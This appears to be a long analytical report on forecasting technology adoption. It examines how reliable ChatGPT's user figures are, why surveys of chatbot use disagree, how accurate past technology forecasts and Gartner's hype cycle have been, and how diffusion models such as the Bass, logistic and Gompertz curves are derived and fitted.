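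| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Weekly | OpenAI |

The well-known figure of 100 million ChatGPT users in January 2023 is doubtful. Sherwood News' *Enough talk* reported estimates from Similarweb, a firm that measures web traffic, in which ChatGPT's visitors rose every month until May 2023, when they reached 97 million. Unless the two figures count different things, the January figure must be too high.

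OpenAI announced on 29 September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users, but news reports in November treated the figure as new. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quoted OpenAI's Adam Fry telling the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that ChatGPT went "from one billion to 1.2 in just the last two months". Given the September announcement, most of that growth must have happened in August and September. In early December the company still gave the figure as over 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

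ChatGPT's growth followed an odd pattern. It gained about 50 million weekly users a month between February and October 2025, about 20 million a month from then until July 2026, and about 100 million a month over the next two months. New models may have caused the jump, but so could a change in how OpenAI counts users. OpenAI's researchers say they count logged-in users by account and other visitors by browser cookie, so one person with two devices can count twice. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that it is unclear when OpenAI began including people who are not logged in. The number of distinct people is probably below 1.2 billion, by an unknown amount.

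OpenAI's announcement of 31 July 2026 is even harder to place in the series. The company claimed "more than one billion active users" across all its products and did not say over what period it counted them, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported. Facebook took about eight and a half years to reach a billion users, as The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports, not the six years given in the BNN Bloomberg article.

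### The missed target

In late 2024, when ChatGPT had 250 million users, OpenAI set out to reach 1 billion within a year, according to GZERO Media. In late 2025, Muppidi put the count just below 900 million in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up*. ChatGPT reached 1 billion about seven months late, as The Information first reported.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast divided by outcome |
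| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI employees, November 2022 | ChatGPT users in its first week | At most 100,000 | Over 1 million | Below 0.1 |
| OpenAI, late 2024 | Weekly users at the end of 2025 | 1 billion | 800 to 900 million | 1.1 to 1.25 |

The target was a good forecast by the standards of the other cases. To reach it, ChatGPT needed to quadruple its users in about a year. It more than tripled them, so a forecast of no growth would have been less than a third of the actual number. Companies often set targets to motivate staff and impress investors, so it isn't surprising that this one was a little too high. By late 2024 OpenAI had two years of user data, which its employees had lacked when they placed their bets.

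### Why surveys of the same month disagree

Surveys measure chatbot use independently of OpenAI's own counts, although most of the good ones cover only the United States. Pew Research Center found that 33% of American adults had used a chatbot in August 2024 and that 49% used one in February 2026. Gottfried and colleagues reported that about a quarter used one every day and 44% used ChatGPT. In February 2026, Edison Research found that 52% of adults had used an AI platform in the past week. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) put the figure at 65% by May.

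The two February surveys, taken less than two weeks apart, can't both be right if they measured the same behaviour. Weekly users are a subset of all chatbot users, so weekly use should be well below Pew's 49%. Edison surveyed about 1,000 people, so its margin of error is roughly three points, which is too small to explain the gap.

The more likely cause is the wording of the questions. Pew asked about chatbots, while Edison asked about AI platforms and reported results for Copilot and Meta AI, among others. People come across Copilot in Microsoft's software and Meta AI in WhatsApp, and may not think of either as a chatbot.

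Polls by the research group Epoch AI show how much the wording of a question can affect reported AI use. In *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), 39% of registered voters said in November 2025 that they used AI tools at least once or twice a week. In another poll by the same polling firm, about 57% of respondents had used at least one AI service in the past week. Someone who asked Gemini one question that week counts toward the 57% but may not consider themselves a weekly user. The second poll also named the services, which probably reminded people of uses they had forgotten.

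Survey results can also differ because the surveys cover different ages. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024, the same month as Pew, and found that 39.5% had used generative AI. Pew's 33% includes people over 64. If about 15% of them had used a chatbot, Pew's figure for people under 65 would have been about 38%, close to the economists' result.

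Current chatbot use may have risen by more than the 16 points in Pew's surveys, because Pew changed its question. Before 2026, it asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, which would include people who tried ChatGPT once and gave up. The 2026 survey counted people who "do not use chatbots at all" as non-users.

### Faster than the PC and the internet?

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compares the adoption of generative AI, personal computers and the internet, starting from each technology's first mass-market product. It uses ChatGPT's release for generative AI, the IBM PC of 1981 for personal computers, and the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995. Generative AI reached 39.5% adoption after about two years, compared with 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for the PC after three.

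The starting dates favour AI somewhat, since 1981 and 1995 were not the first years people could use a computer or go online. A larger difference is what people had to buy. An IBM PC cost well over a thousand dollars, and using the internet at home required a computer and a subscription. By 2022 nearly everyone who wanted to try ChatGPT already had a device that could open it. The comparison describes the speed of adoption accurately, but AI spread so quickly partly because people had already bought smartphones and broadband connections.

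Growth since then has been less unusual. In Pew's data, the odds that an American adult uses a chatbot grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year between August 2024 and February 2026. In Comscore's data, the odds of owning a smartphone grew at almost exactly the same rate between late 2011 and late 2013. Chatbots stand out mainly for their first two years, when their use rose from almost nothing to a third of the population. Smartphones took about seven years to reach that share.

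Pew also asked non-users how likely they were to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 5% said highly likely, 16% somewhat likely and 40% not at all likely. If everyone in the first two groups starts and nobody stops, use will reach about 60% in February 2027. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, twice as many as said they didn't know how. Stated plans were a poor guide to headset sales in 2016, but trying a chatbot is free, so these plans may predict use better.

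American surveys can't confirm the worldwide number of ChatGPT users. Epoch AI found that the share of American voters using AI weekly barely changed in the second half of 2025, while daily ChatGPT users in India grew sevenfold over the year. By then, India had more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States.

### Two pauses that looked like peaks

In June 2023 traffic to ChatGPT's website fell by more than 7%, the first drop since its launch, and the number of new users fell by almost a third. Sherwood News took this as a sign that the novelty might be wearing off. About a year later ChatGPT had some 200 million weekly users, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*.

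Two ordinary causes could explain much of the dip. Many students stop studying in June, and Similarweb's count of web visitors did not include use of the iPhone app that OpenAI had released in May. Web traffic still understated ChatGPT's growth two years later. Epoch AI found that the site's traffic grew only 1.5-fold in the year to November 2025, while ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled.

The evidence for a plateau was better in the spring of 2026. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Are AI’s Consumer Applications Hitting a Wall?* that the number of daily chatbot users had fallen in four of the past five months, according to data from the app-tracking firm Apptopia. OpenAI had missed its target, and its growth had slowed to less than half the rate of 2025. Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market fell below half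 for the first time in June, as Google's Gemini gained users.

Edison's surveys, however, found that weekly use among American adults rose by 13 points that same spring, between February and May, far more than sampling error would produce. Both findings can be true, because daily use can fall while weekly use rises if newcomers open a chatbot only occasionally. Apptopia's data may also cover other countries, and they leave out people who use chatbots on the web.

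Kantrowitz was right that growth had slowed, and he only suggested that consumer AI "might be plateauing". A reader who concluded that ChatGPT had reached its limit would have been wrong within months. A forecast that it would still have 900 million users in September 2026 would have been 25% too low, by OpenAI's count.

### What was different in 2022

Ease of access can't explain why ChatGPT succeeded where Messenger's bots failed. Both were free to try and required no new hardware, which made rapid growth possible and helps explain why ChatGPT spread so much faster than headsets or smart glasses. But Facebook had the advantage, with 900 million people who could open a bot without installing anything, while ChatGPT began as a website with no users.

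Fox Business' *Facebook Kills its "Answer" to Siri and Alexa* said Facebook's M failed because the company was late and its technology was unimpressive. Being late is a weak explanation, because ChatGPT came out eleven years after Siri and eight years after Alexa, when people were even more used to their existing assistants.

The quality of the technology explains much more. Like ChatGPT, Facebook's M was meant to be a single text assistant for all sorts of requests, but people had to step in when the software failed. Facebook could pay a team to help 2,000 users, but not a billion. ChatGPT could answer most questions without human help, though often with mistakes, so OpenAI could open it to everyone at once.

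Better software also let people use ChatGPT straight away for many everyday tasks, whereas a florist's bot was useful only for buying flowers, which people could already do on the florist's website. In Epoch AI's poll, 58% of people who had used AI in the past week had looked up information with it, 32% had got help with writing and 30% had asked for advice. Fry estimates that people now make about a fifth as many search-like queries on ChatGPT as they do on Google.

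ChatGPT users also seem to find more uses over time, unlike the early Alexa owners who settled for timers and music. Six months after signing up, they send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for almost twice as many kinds of work, according to OpenAI figures in TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). If those averages leave out people who have quit, they overstate how much a typical newcomer's use grows.

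The free tier probably mattered more to ChatGPT's size than to its initial appeal. More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, but they are only about 8% of its weekly users. OpenAI now funds free use partly through advertising, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. Nobody knows how many of the rest would have paid if they had to. Amazon's losses on Alexa show that heavy free use can be expensive for the provider.

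Facebook's later history is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The company, now called Meta, has added a modern assistant, Meta AI, to Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram, and claims it has a billion monthly users. Epoch AI cautions that many of them may have opened it by accident, and Meta AI trails ChatGPT and Gemini in American surveys. Even so, the same company, offering the same kind of free access, has probably done far better with new technology than it did in 2016.

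Capable software was not enough, however. OpenAI had offered developers access to GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, since 2020, but most people had never heard of it. ChatGPT made a similar model available on a free web page with a text box. OpenAI's employees had worked with such models for years and could easily see ChatGPT as a modest improvement, but it was the first one most of the public had tried. That may be why the employees guessed so low.

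## How accurate are technology forecasts in general, and which way do they err?

Most of the early forecasts for headsets and smart glasses were many times too high, while OpenAI's employees expected at most a tenth as many users as ChatGPT had in its first week. To learn which error is more common, researchers have to collect old forecasts and score them all by the same rule. The few who have tried report success rates that range from 14% to 76%, largely because they defined success differently.

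### What the reviewers counted as a success

In the mid-1980s Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor who studied forecasts of fast-growing markets, and Conrad Berenson reviewed a sample of technology forecasts from the previous 20 years. Fewer than one in four had come true, according to Influencer Relations' *No Alternative To Megamistakes?*. Schnaars put the share that came true at about 20% in his book *Megamistakes* (1989), which The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts* reviewed. The book argues by example, so the success rate it reports may be low partly because spectacular failures make better examples.

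In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, listed 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. They judged fewer than half to be good and timely. "Very likely" usually means a chance well above 50%, so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that later reviewed old long-range forecasts, saw little value in scoring the list again because it found Albright's method reasonable.

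Albright counted an innovation as timely if it occurred at any point before the end of the century. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) instead scored several hundred forecasts that each gave a year for some event. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year. A five-year forecast could therefore be off by up to a year and a half, and a fifteen-year forecast by up to four and a half years. The work began as a study for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

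Kott and Perconti (2018), two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported the highest accuracy score in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 predictions about the year 2020 from five sources published in the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior army scientists judged whether each technology existed, and could give partial credit. A prediction was entirely true if a working system had passed its tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use in any country.

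In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Jeffrey Funk (2017) instead used sales to check how large the markets had become for the "breakthrough technologies" that *MIT Technology Review* had picked.

| Review | What the forecasts were about | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schnaars, 1989 | Growth markets for new technologies | Forecast proved accurate | About 20% |
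| Albright | 100 innovations expected by 2000 | Experts rated it good and timely | Under 50% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated events, up to 10 years ahead | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 38% to 39% |
| | Dated events, 11 or more years ahead | Same | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies expected by 2020 | A working system existed | 76% |
| Funk | "Breakthrough technologies" | Sales above $10 billion | Four technologies |

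Kott and Perconti call their result far higher than the 14%, but the same forecast can succeed under one rule and fail under the other. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it was ready by 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success because the weapon existed in 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because they allow an error of 30% of the 24 years, or about seven years, so the weapon had to appear between 2013 and 2027. Fye and colleagues also left out forecasts for more than 20 years ahead, which are nearly all that Kott and Perconti scored.

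The difficulty of the 81 predictions is also unclear, because nobody scored a baseline, such as a list of the weapons that armies were already developing in the 1990s. In a smaller study that Kott and Perconti cite, forecasters in 1981 sorted 18 possible developments in mental health care into nine that would happen and nine that would not. They got 13 right, or 72%, compared with about nine expected from random guessing. On the other hand, the military list could not have scored 100%, because some of its predictions contradict each other. For example, one source expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on aircraft.

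Kott and Perconti also use a more generous measure, under which a prediction is correct if people are still making progress on the technology and investing in it. By that measure, 89% of the predictions were correct. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 125 million headsets would also count as correct, since companies are still developing headsets.

### Availability and adoption

Kott and Perconti chose not to score adoption because, they argue, it depends not only on a technology's maturity but also on market conditions or, for a weapon, on whether there is a war. That makes sense for a laboratory deciding what to research, but someone forecasting adoption has to forecast those conditions too. IDC's forecast for 2020 would have been entirely true if it had said only that virtual reality headsets would be available, but the number it gave was 19 times too high.

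Kahn and Wiener's list has the same problem. They expected automated grocery and department stores, and the economist John Kay pointed out that these were technically feasible but people didn't want them. Since people can't adopt something that doesn't exist, forecasters' high score for predicting availability is at best an upper limit on how well they would have predicted use.

The forecast events in Fye and colleagues' study could include a technology reaching a stated level of adoption, but the success rates above combine all kinds of event. TechCast, a long-running project, asks experts what year a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. According to Kott and Perconti, the project reports average errors of +3 and −1 years for forecasts made ten years ahead. That would be remarkably accurate, but TechCast apparently relied on experts' opinions to judge whether a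 technology had reached 30%, which is a much weaker check than a survey or a sales count.

Schnaars and Funk come closest to testing adoption because they looked at markets, but a market forecast can be wrong by its target date and look right later. Schnaars's examples include the fax machine, whose makers waited about twenty years for sales to take off. Sales reached nearly 300,000 in 1987, after prices had fallen dramatically, and a passage in *Quote dump for Megamistakes* says that these sales "warranted the optimism" of the early forecasts. A company that had built a factory in the 1960s because of those forecasts would probably have closed it by then.

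### Which way the errors run

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. But if the study compared only events that had already happened, it left out the technologies that never arrived, which are the worst cases of expecting something too early.

Forecasts of how much would change look more biased. More than half of the innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast did not occur in the twentieth century. Kay thought that anyone who had extended the trends of 1966 would have expected far too much change in materials, transport, medicine and everyday life, as Kahn and Wiener did, and too little only in electronics.

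Funk's review shows why it is hard to settle which way forecasts err, because the answer depends on whether one starts from the magazine's picks or from the technologies that grew large. Only four of the picks had sales above $10 billion, which suggests that the editors expected too much. But they also missed eight of the twelve technologies he found above that level, including three with sales above $100 billion.

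Most reviewers start from published forecasts, and people mostly publish forecasts about technologies they expect to matter. A firm is less likely to write a report on a product it thinks will flop, and there is no forecast to score for a technology nobody has noticed. Such a review will therefore include many forecasts that could prove too high and few that could prove too low. Kott and Perconti consider their lack of data on missed technologies perhaps the most serious limitation of their study, and say that missing a technology is just as bad as a false alarm.

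The reviewers agree much more about which technologies are easiest to forecast. In Albright's review, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while in every other field less than about 50% were. Kott and Perconti rated 36 of 38 predictions about sensing, communication and command as at least half true, compared with 30 of 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they found nothing in their data to explain why.

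Albright suggests that by 1967 computing power was already growing steadily while its cost fell, so forecasters had a trend to extend. This fits another finding by Fye and colleagues, that of nine features of a forecast, only method and horizon clearly affected accuracy. Forecasters who extended quantitative trends did better on timing than those who relied on opinion, according to New Space Economy. But trends in computing power or cost mainly help forecasters predict what engineers will be able to build and at what price. Headsets and smart glasses, which are also electronic products, did become better and cheaper after 2013, but the forecasts for them failed because far fewer people wanted them than the forecasters had assumed.

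### The hype cycle as a forecast

The best-known pattern for new technologies is the hype cycle, a curve that Jackie Fenn of Gartner introduced in 1995. It begins with a trigger, which Gartner says can be a product launch. Attention rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", then recovers more slowly to a "plateau of productivity". Every year Gartner's analysts place dozens of technologies on the curve and estimate how long each will take to reach the plateau.

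The hype cycle curve shows attention, but Gartner has linked it to adoption. In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (2003), Linden and Fenn wrote that there is almost no adoption at the peak, often well under 5% of the target audience when the recovery starts, and about 30% when the plateau begins. A normal technology reaches the plateau in five to eight years, a fast one in two to four, and a slow one in ten or twenty. So when Gartner places a normal technology at the start of the curve, it is forecasting roughly 30% adoption in five to eight years. Linden and Fenn said that most technologies follow the pattern because people stay the same even when the technology changes.

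Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the cycle in Gartner's own technology databases and found that the data did not match Gartner's reports. They kept the idea of hype, but proposed that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within ordinary models of a technology's life, without assuming that the full cycle will appear.

The investor Michael Mullany reviewed the annual hype cycle charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). His firm, Icon Ventures, said the charts had predicted adoption "not that well". The first chart, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, which became commonplace, emergent computing, which disappeared from view, and speech recognition, which looked almost ready but took decades longer.

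The Economist extended his work with more of Gartner's data. In *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), it estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that enter the trough never recover. If the other four in ten all reach wide use, then only about half of technologies enter the trough. Cloud computing and social media, for example, spread without entering it.

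The critic David Gerard points out that Gartner put smartphones on its recovery slope in 2006 without ever having placed them at the peak. Anyone who followed the annual charts would have had no early warning of how successful smartphones would be in the following decade.

These tests have their own weakness, because a technology can disappear from a chart without failing. Gartner (2024) listed three entries it had dropped from that year's AI chart. It had merged one into a broader entry and moved another to a different chart. It removed only the third, AI kits for makers and teachers, because of "a lack of hype". A researcher who treated every disappearance as a failure would have counted three failures instead of at most one. The Economist also quoted Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania, who warned that it is hard to say anything definitive because the data are based on "vibes".

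### Gartner's reply

In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, a speaker says that some technologies enter the trough and never come out, and that Gartner regularly checks whether a technology has become obsolete or merged into something else. Linden and Fenn had already named such exceptions in 2003: technologies that go extinct, "ghosts" that work but attract too few users, and "phoenixes" that go through hype and disappointment repeatedly.

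This answers the complaint that Gartner ignores failures, but it makes the cycle less useful as a forecast. If a technology can recover, vanish, merge, stall or start again, almost any outcome fits the cycle. Analysts' labels could still be checked against what happened later, and those from 2003 have a mixed record. Linden and Fenn listed virtual reality among technologies that had shrunk to niche uses, which still looks fair. They also called video on demand a ghost, but streaming later made it one of the most common ways to watch television.

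A more modest defence of the hype cycle is that it was always meant as advice to buyers, who should neither buy a technology because it is fashionable nor ignore it because it isn't. That advice can be sound even if most technologies don't follow the curve. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) similarly argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. But Gartner also calls its chart an "objective map". According to the review *A model for picking technology winners?*, Fenn's book on the cycle also claims to offer managers a proven way to anticipate innovation in their industry, and that claim does depend on accuracy.

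Generative AI's position on the hype cycle depends on whose adoption is measured. When Gartner's speaker said that it was entering the trough, he was describing the mood among Gartner's business clients. In August 2024, according to the Economist column, 5.1% of American firms were using AI to produce goods and services, about what Linden and Fenn would have expected at that stage. But 33% of American adults had already used a chatbot that month, which would put the public on the plateau. Linden and Fenn accept that a technology can have different positions for different users, so the cycle's predictions can be checked only if Gartner first specifies which users it means.

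The column suggested that "easy come, easy go" was a better guide to AI's future than the hype cycle. It gave no dated forecast to score, but the share of firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, had roughly doubled by late 2025, and ChatGPT's weekly users have grown about sixfold since mid-2024. The Economist was probably right that few technologies complete the cycle, but that didn't help much in judging AI.

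### Do incentives push market forecasts up?

Critics often blame high market forecasts on the business of selling them. At least 23 organisations worldwide sell technology forecasts as their main product, according to a count that Kott and Perconti cite, and many of their customers make the technologies being forecast. A start-up raising money can use a forecast of a huge market in its pitch, but has little use for a forecast of a small one. Influencer Relations, which writes about the analyst business, calls vendors' demand for forecasts "irresistible". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a review of research on hype, makes the broader claim that hype always benefits some people and harms others, and that people often take part in it to profit from a moment of high expectations.

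None of this shows that forecasting firms' customers cause the forecasts to be higher. A direct test would compare a firm's forecasts for companies selling a technology with its forecasts for clients who would lose money by overestimating it, but nobody seems to have published one. Berenson and Schnaars had a simpler explanation: forecasters failed because they were enamoured of the technology, were swayed by the spirit of the times, and neglected the basics of the markets it was supposed to serve. Kahn and Wiener also expected too much, even though they weren't selling the technologies they forecast, such as artificial moons.

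Press coverage could make forecasts seem too high even if every forecaster were honest. Suppose five firms forecast sales of 4, 7, 10, 14 and 25 million for a product that goes on to sell 10 million. The middle forecast is exactly right, but if newspapers print only the largest, readers will remember a forecast that was 2.5 times actual sales. This explanation is plausible, but it remains conjecture until someone compares the forecasts that firms issued with those that newspapers printed. At least one site, PhoneArena, reported IHS's pessimistic forecast for smart glasses as well as its optimistic one in 2013. Selective coverage can explain the headset forecasts of 2016 only if other firms issued much lower ones that have since been forgotten.

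There is slightly better evidence that forecasters face no consequences for a miss. Funk notes that other kinds of forecast are often highly reliable, supposedly because someone holds the forecasters to account, while hardly anyone checks public forecasts of technology. Forecasters can also revise a number until it is nearly right, so a client who looks up the latest version at the end of the year will see a small error. IDC's forecast of headset shipments in 2022, for example, went from almost twice the actual figure in March to only 10% too high in late December. According to Influencer Relations, it is not unusual for a forecast to become more accurate this way.

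Companies that answer to investors have more to lose from missing a forecast, which may make them cautious. Apple beat its own goal for the iPhone, and Facebook and Sony talked about hundreds of thousands of headset sales while research firms forecast millions. But these are a few famous cases, and the companies were talking about the near future, which is easier to forecast. Google, which also has shareholders, was far too optimistic about its phone-based headsets.

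Forecasts that turn out too low are less rare than the headset cases suggest, so incentives don't push every published forecast up. Omdia sells market research, yet its forecast for AI glasses in 2025 was far too low. Gartner's *The Latest Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Puts Control Ahead of Capability* mentions technologies that are "accelerating faster than expected", so Gartner had expected them to take longer. OpenAI's employees had good reason to hope that ChatGPT would succeed, but they still guessed too low.

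## Which diffusion models forecast adoption best?

Extending a trend may work better than relying on opinion, but adoption rarely follows a straight line for long, so a forecaster has to choose a curve. A diffusion model is an equation for that curve. In *Technological forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) identified 29 models that researchers had proposed. Frank Bass, an American marketing scholar, published the Bass model in 1969.

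### The Bass model

Bass assumed that people who have not yet adopted a product do so at a rate of p + qF, where F is the share of all eventual adopters who already have it. The innovation coefficient, p, is the part of the rate that does not depend on anyone else, and the imitation coefficient, q, sets how much the rate rises as others adopt. If p is 0.03 a year and q is 0.38, the rate is 3% a year at launch and 22% a year once half of the eventual adopters have the product.

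Multiplying this chance by the share who have not yet adopted, 1 − F, gives the speed at which F grows:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

To solve this, move everything containing F to one side and integrate, starting from F = 0 at launch. The fraction 1/[(p + qF)(1 − F)] splits into [q/(p + qF) + 1/(1 − F)]/(p + q), and each part integrates to a logarithm:

ln[(p + qF)/(p(1 − F))] = (p + q)t

Rearranging gives F at any time t after launch:

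F(t) = (1 − exp(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)exp(−(p+q)t))

Multiplying F(t) by the market potential, m, turns the share into a number of people or households.

New adoptions peak when (p + qF)(1 − F) is largest, at F = 1/2 − p/(2q). The time from launch to the peak is ln(q/p)/(p + q). With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, the peak comes 6.2 years after launch, when 46% of the eventual adopters have the product. If p is larger than q, sales are highest at launch and then fall. *The Bass Model*, by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, illustrates this pattern with blockbuster films.

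Researchers have usually interpreted q as word of mouth, but other things can produce the same curve. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, point out that some products, such as the telephone, become more useful as more people own them, and that people also buy things to signal status. Other researchers explain the curve without any influence between people. If incomes differ and the price keeps falling, the number of people who can afford the product grows each year and can also follow an S-curve. The explanation matters for forecasting because growth that depends on falling prices will stop when prices stop falling.

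### Three launches that look the same

This example counts adopters per 100 households for three invented products, Quick, Slow and Niche. Every household will eventually want Quick and Slow, but imitation is weaker for Slow. Niche appeals to only 30 households in 100, but those households are keen to adopt it.

| | Quick | Slow | Niche |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market potential (m) | 100 | 100 | 30 |
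| Innovation coefficient (p) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Imitation coefficient (q) | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Adopters by year 1 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Adopters by year 2 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| Adopters by year 4 | 23.3 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Adopters by year 10 | 81 | 54 | 29 |
| Adopters by year 20 | 100 | 93 | 30 |

After one year, the three products' adoption levels are too similar to distinguish with a survey of 1,000 households, but after ten years Quick has almost three times as many adopters as Niche.

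First-year sales look the same for all three products because they depend almost entirely on p times m, which is 3 in each case. Imitation adds little that year because there are few adopters to imitate. Launch sales are therefore a rough measure of p times m but provide almost no information about long-run adoption, since a small group of enthusiasts and a large population with a mild interest can produce the same launch sales.

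By year four, Quick has the most adopters, while Slow and Niche have the same number, even though Slow will eventually reach 100 and Niche only 30. The only sign of this difference is in their yearly sales, which are still rising for Slow but have just started to fall for Niche. In real sales data, a forecaster could easily mistake that small fall for a weak Christmas season.

### Logistic and Gompertz curves

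If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn and Dediu fitted to smartphones. Nobody then adopts independently, so the forecaster has to start the curve with some adopters already in place. The logistic curve is symmetric, and growth is fastest when adoption reaches half its ceiling.

Benjamin Gompertz devised another S-curve in the nineteenth century to describe human mortality:

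F(t) = exp(−exp(−(a + bt)))

Here *a* sets the timing and *b* sets the speed. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Gompertz curve reaches its fastest growth earlier than the logistic. Its growth peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, of the ceiling, and it then takes longer to level off. If both curves take four years to rise from 10% to 50% of the ceiling, the logistic needs another four years to reach 90%, while the Gompertz needs a little over six. The Bass curve is more flexible, with growth fastest at 46% of the ceiling for Quick and at 37% for Niche.

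The choice between a logistic and a Gompertz curve greatly affects the estimated ceiling, which is the share of households that will eventually adopt a product. If yearly adoption peaks when 20 households in 100 have the product, the ceiling is 40 in 100 on a logistic curve and 54 in 100 on a Gompertz curve. A forecaster who has correctly identified the peak therefore still has to choose a curve to estimate the ceiling.

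Past data often give little help in choosing between the models. Van Brempt (2019), in *Forecasting modellen voor nieuwe producten*, fitted all three to mobile phone subscriptions in five European countries. They fitted well where growth was smooth, but none could account for the fluctuations elsewhere. One of the main criticisms he lists is that the models are not distinct enough from each other.

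### Estimating the curve before launch

Before a launch there are no sales to fit, so the forecaster must estimate m, p and q from other sources. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014) reviews the main methods for durable products and finds few real tests of their accuracy.

Companies most often rely on their managers' judgment. Goodwin and colleagues knew of no study that had tested how well managers predict a new product's sales period by period, but they doubted that managers would do it well. In experiments, people forecast exponential growth poorly even when they can see the earlier data. Managers competing for a budget also have a reason to exaggerate their product's prospects. Goodwin and colleagues recommend using judgment to supply particular inputs to a model and letting the model determine the shape of the curve.

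Purchase surveys are most useful for estimating m. Because people don't always buy what they say they will, researchers scale the answers down. In one scheme, they count 96% of those who give the most positive answer as buyers, and 36% of those who give the second most positive.

Surveys can also ask when people expect to buy. In 2010, Van Ittersum and Feinberg asked students how likely they were to buy a phone with satellite navigation by each of several future dates. The answers gave accurate forecasts after statistical smoothing, but the study covered one product at one university, had eight data points, and looked at most two years ahead. People who will buy only after hearing from their friends can't reliably predict their own purchases before a launch.

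Surveys have a better reputation for everyday goods. *A review of forecasting models for new products* (Mas-Machuca, Sainz and Martinez-Costa, 2014) reports an accuracy within 9% for BASES, a commercial system that tests new products on consumers and compares the results with a database of earlier launches. It adds that such concept tests are less accurate for breakthrough products and for those that spread mainly by word of mouth, two categories that cover most products given a flagship launch.

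The usual alternative is to borrow p and q from similar products that came out earlier and to estimate the market potential separately, since markets change in size. Before satellite television launched in the United States in 1994, for example, managers had to judge whether subscriptions would grow like sales of colour television sets in the 1960s or like cable subscriptions in the 1980s.

Choosing good analogies is hard. In a 2013 study of consumer electronics, Goodwin and colleagues compared products on 13 features, such as whether they were portable and how many days an average consumer would have to work to buy one. They found only weak evidence that analogies chosen this way gave better forecasts than analogies chosen at random. Averaging several analogies helped, but using more than five added little.

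An old product used as an analogy has a complete sales history, but it came out in a different market, and there is evidence that q has been rising for consumer electronics. A recent product is more relevant, but its history may be too short to estimate p and q reliably.

Averaging can't correct for products missing from the records. Lilien and colleagues explain that most published values of p and q come from successes, so they would produce a favourable forecast for any new product. They recommend including the chance of failure in the forecast, but admit that little is known about the sales of innovations that failed. Suppose half of all similar products fail. A curve based on the successful half then predicts how much the new product will sell if it succeeds, but the product's expected sales are only a little over half of that.

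A forecaster can estimate how p and q have varied with the attributes of many earlier products, then predict the new product's values from its own attributes, instead of choosing a few analogies. Forecasters can do this with ordinary regression, or use machine learning to look for more complicated relationships. *Predicting future insurance markets* (Maier and Scherer, 2026) also mentions machine learning as a way to decide how much weight to give each analogy.

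Little evidence supports these methods. One study used several characteristics of countries to choose analogies for the spread of the internet and mobile phones, and another predicted sales of some music albums from sales of others. According to Goodwin and colleagues, neither study made true forecasts, because both used sales from the period they were trying to predict. More complex software would still have the success bias if it learned only from products that had sold well.

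### Estimating the curve from early sales

Once a product is on sale, a forecaster can fit the Bass model to the sales data. Multiplying out the equation for growth shows what those data can reveal. If N is the number of people who have already adopted, then

new adopters per year = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N²

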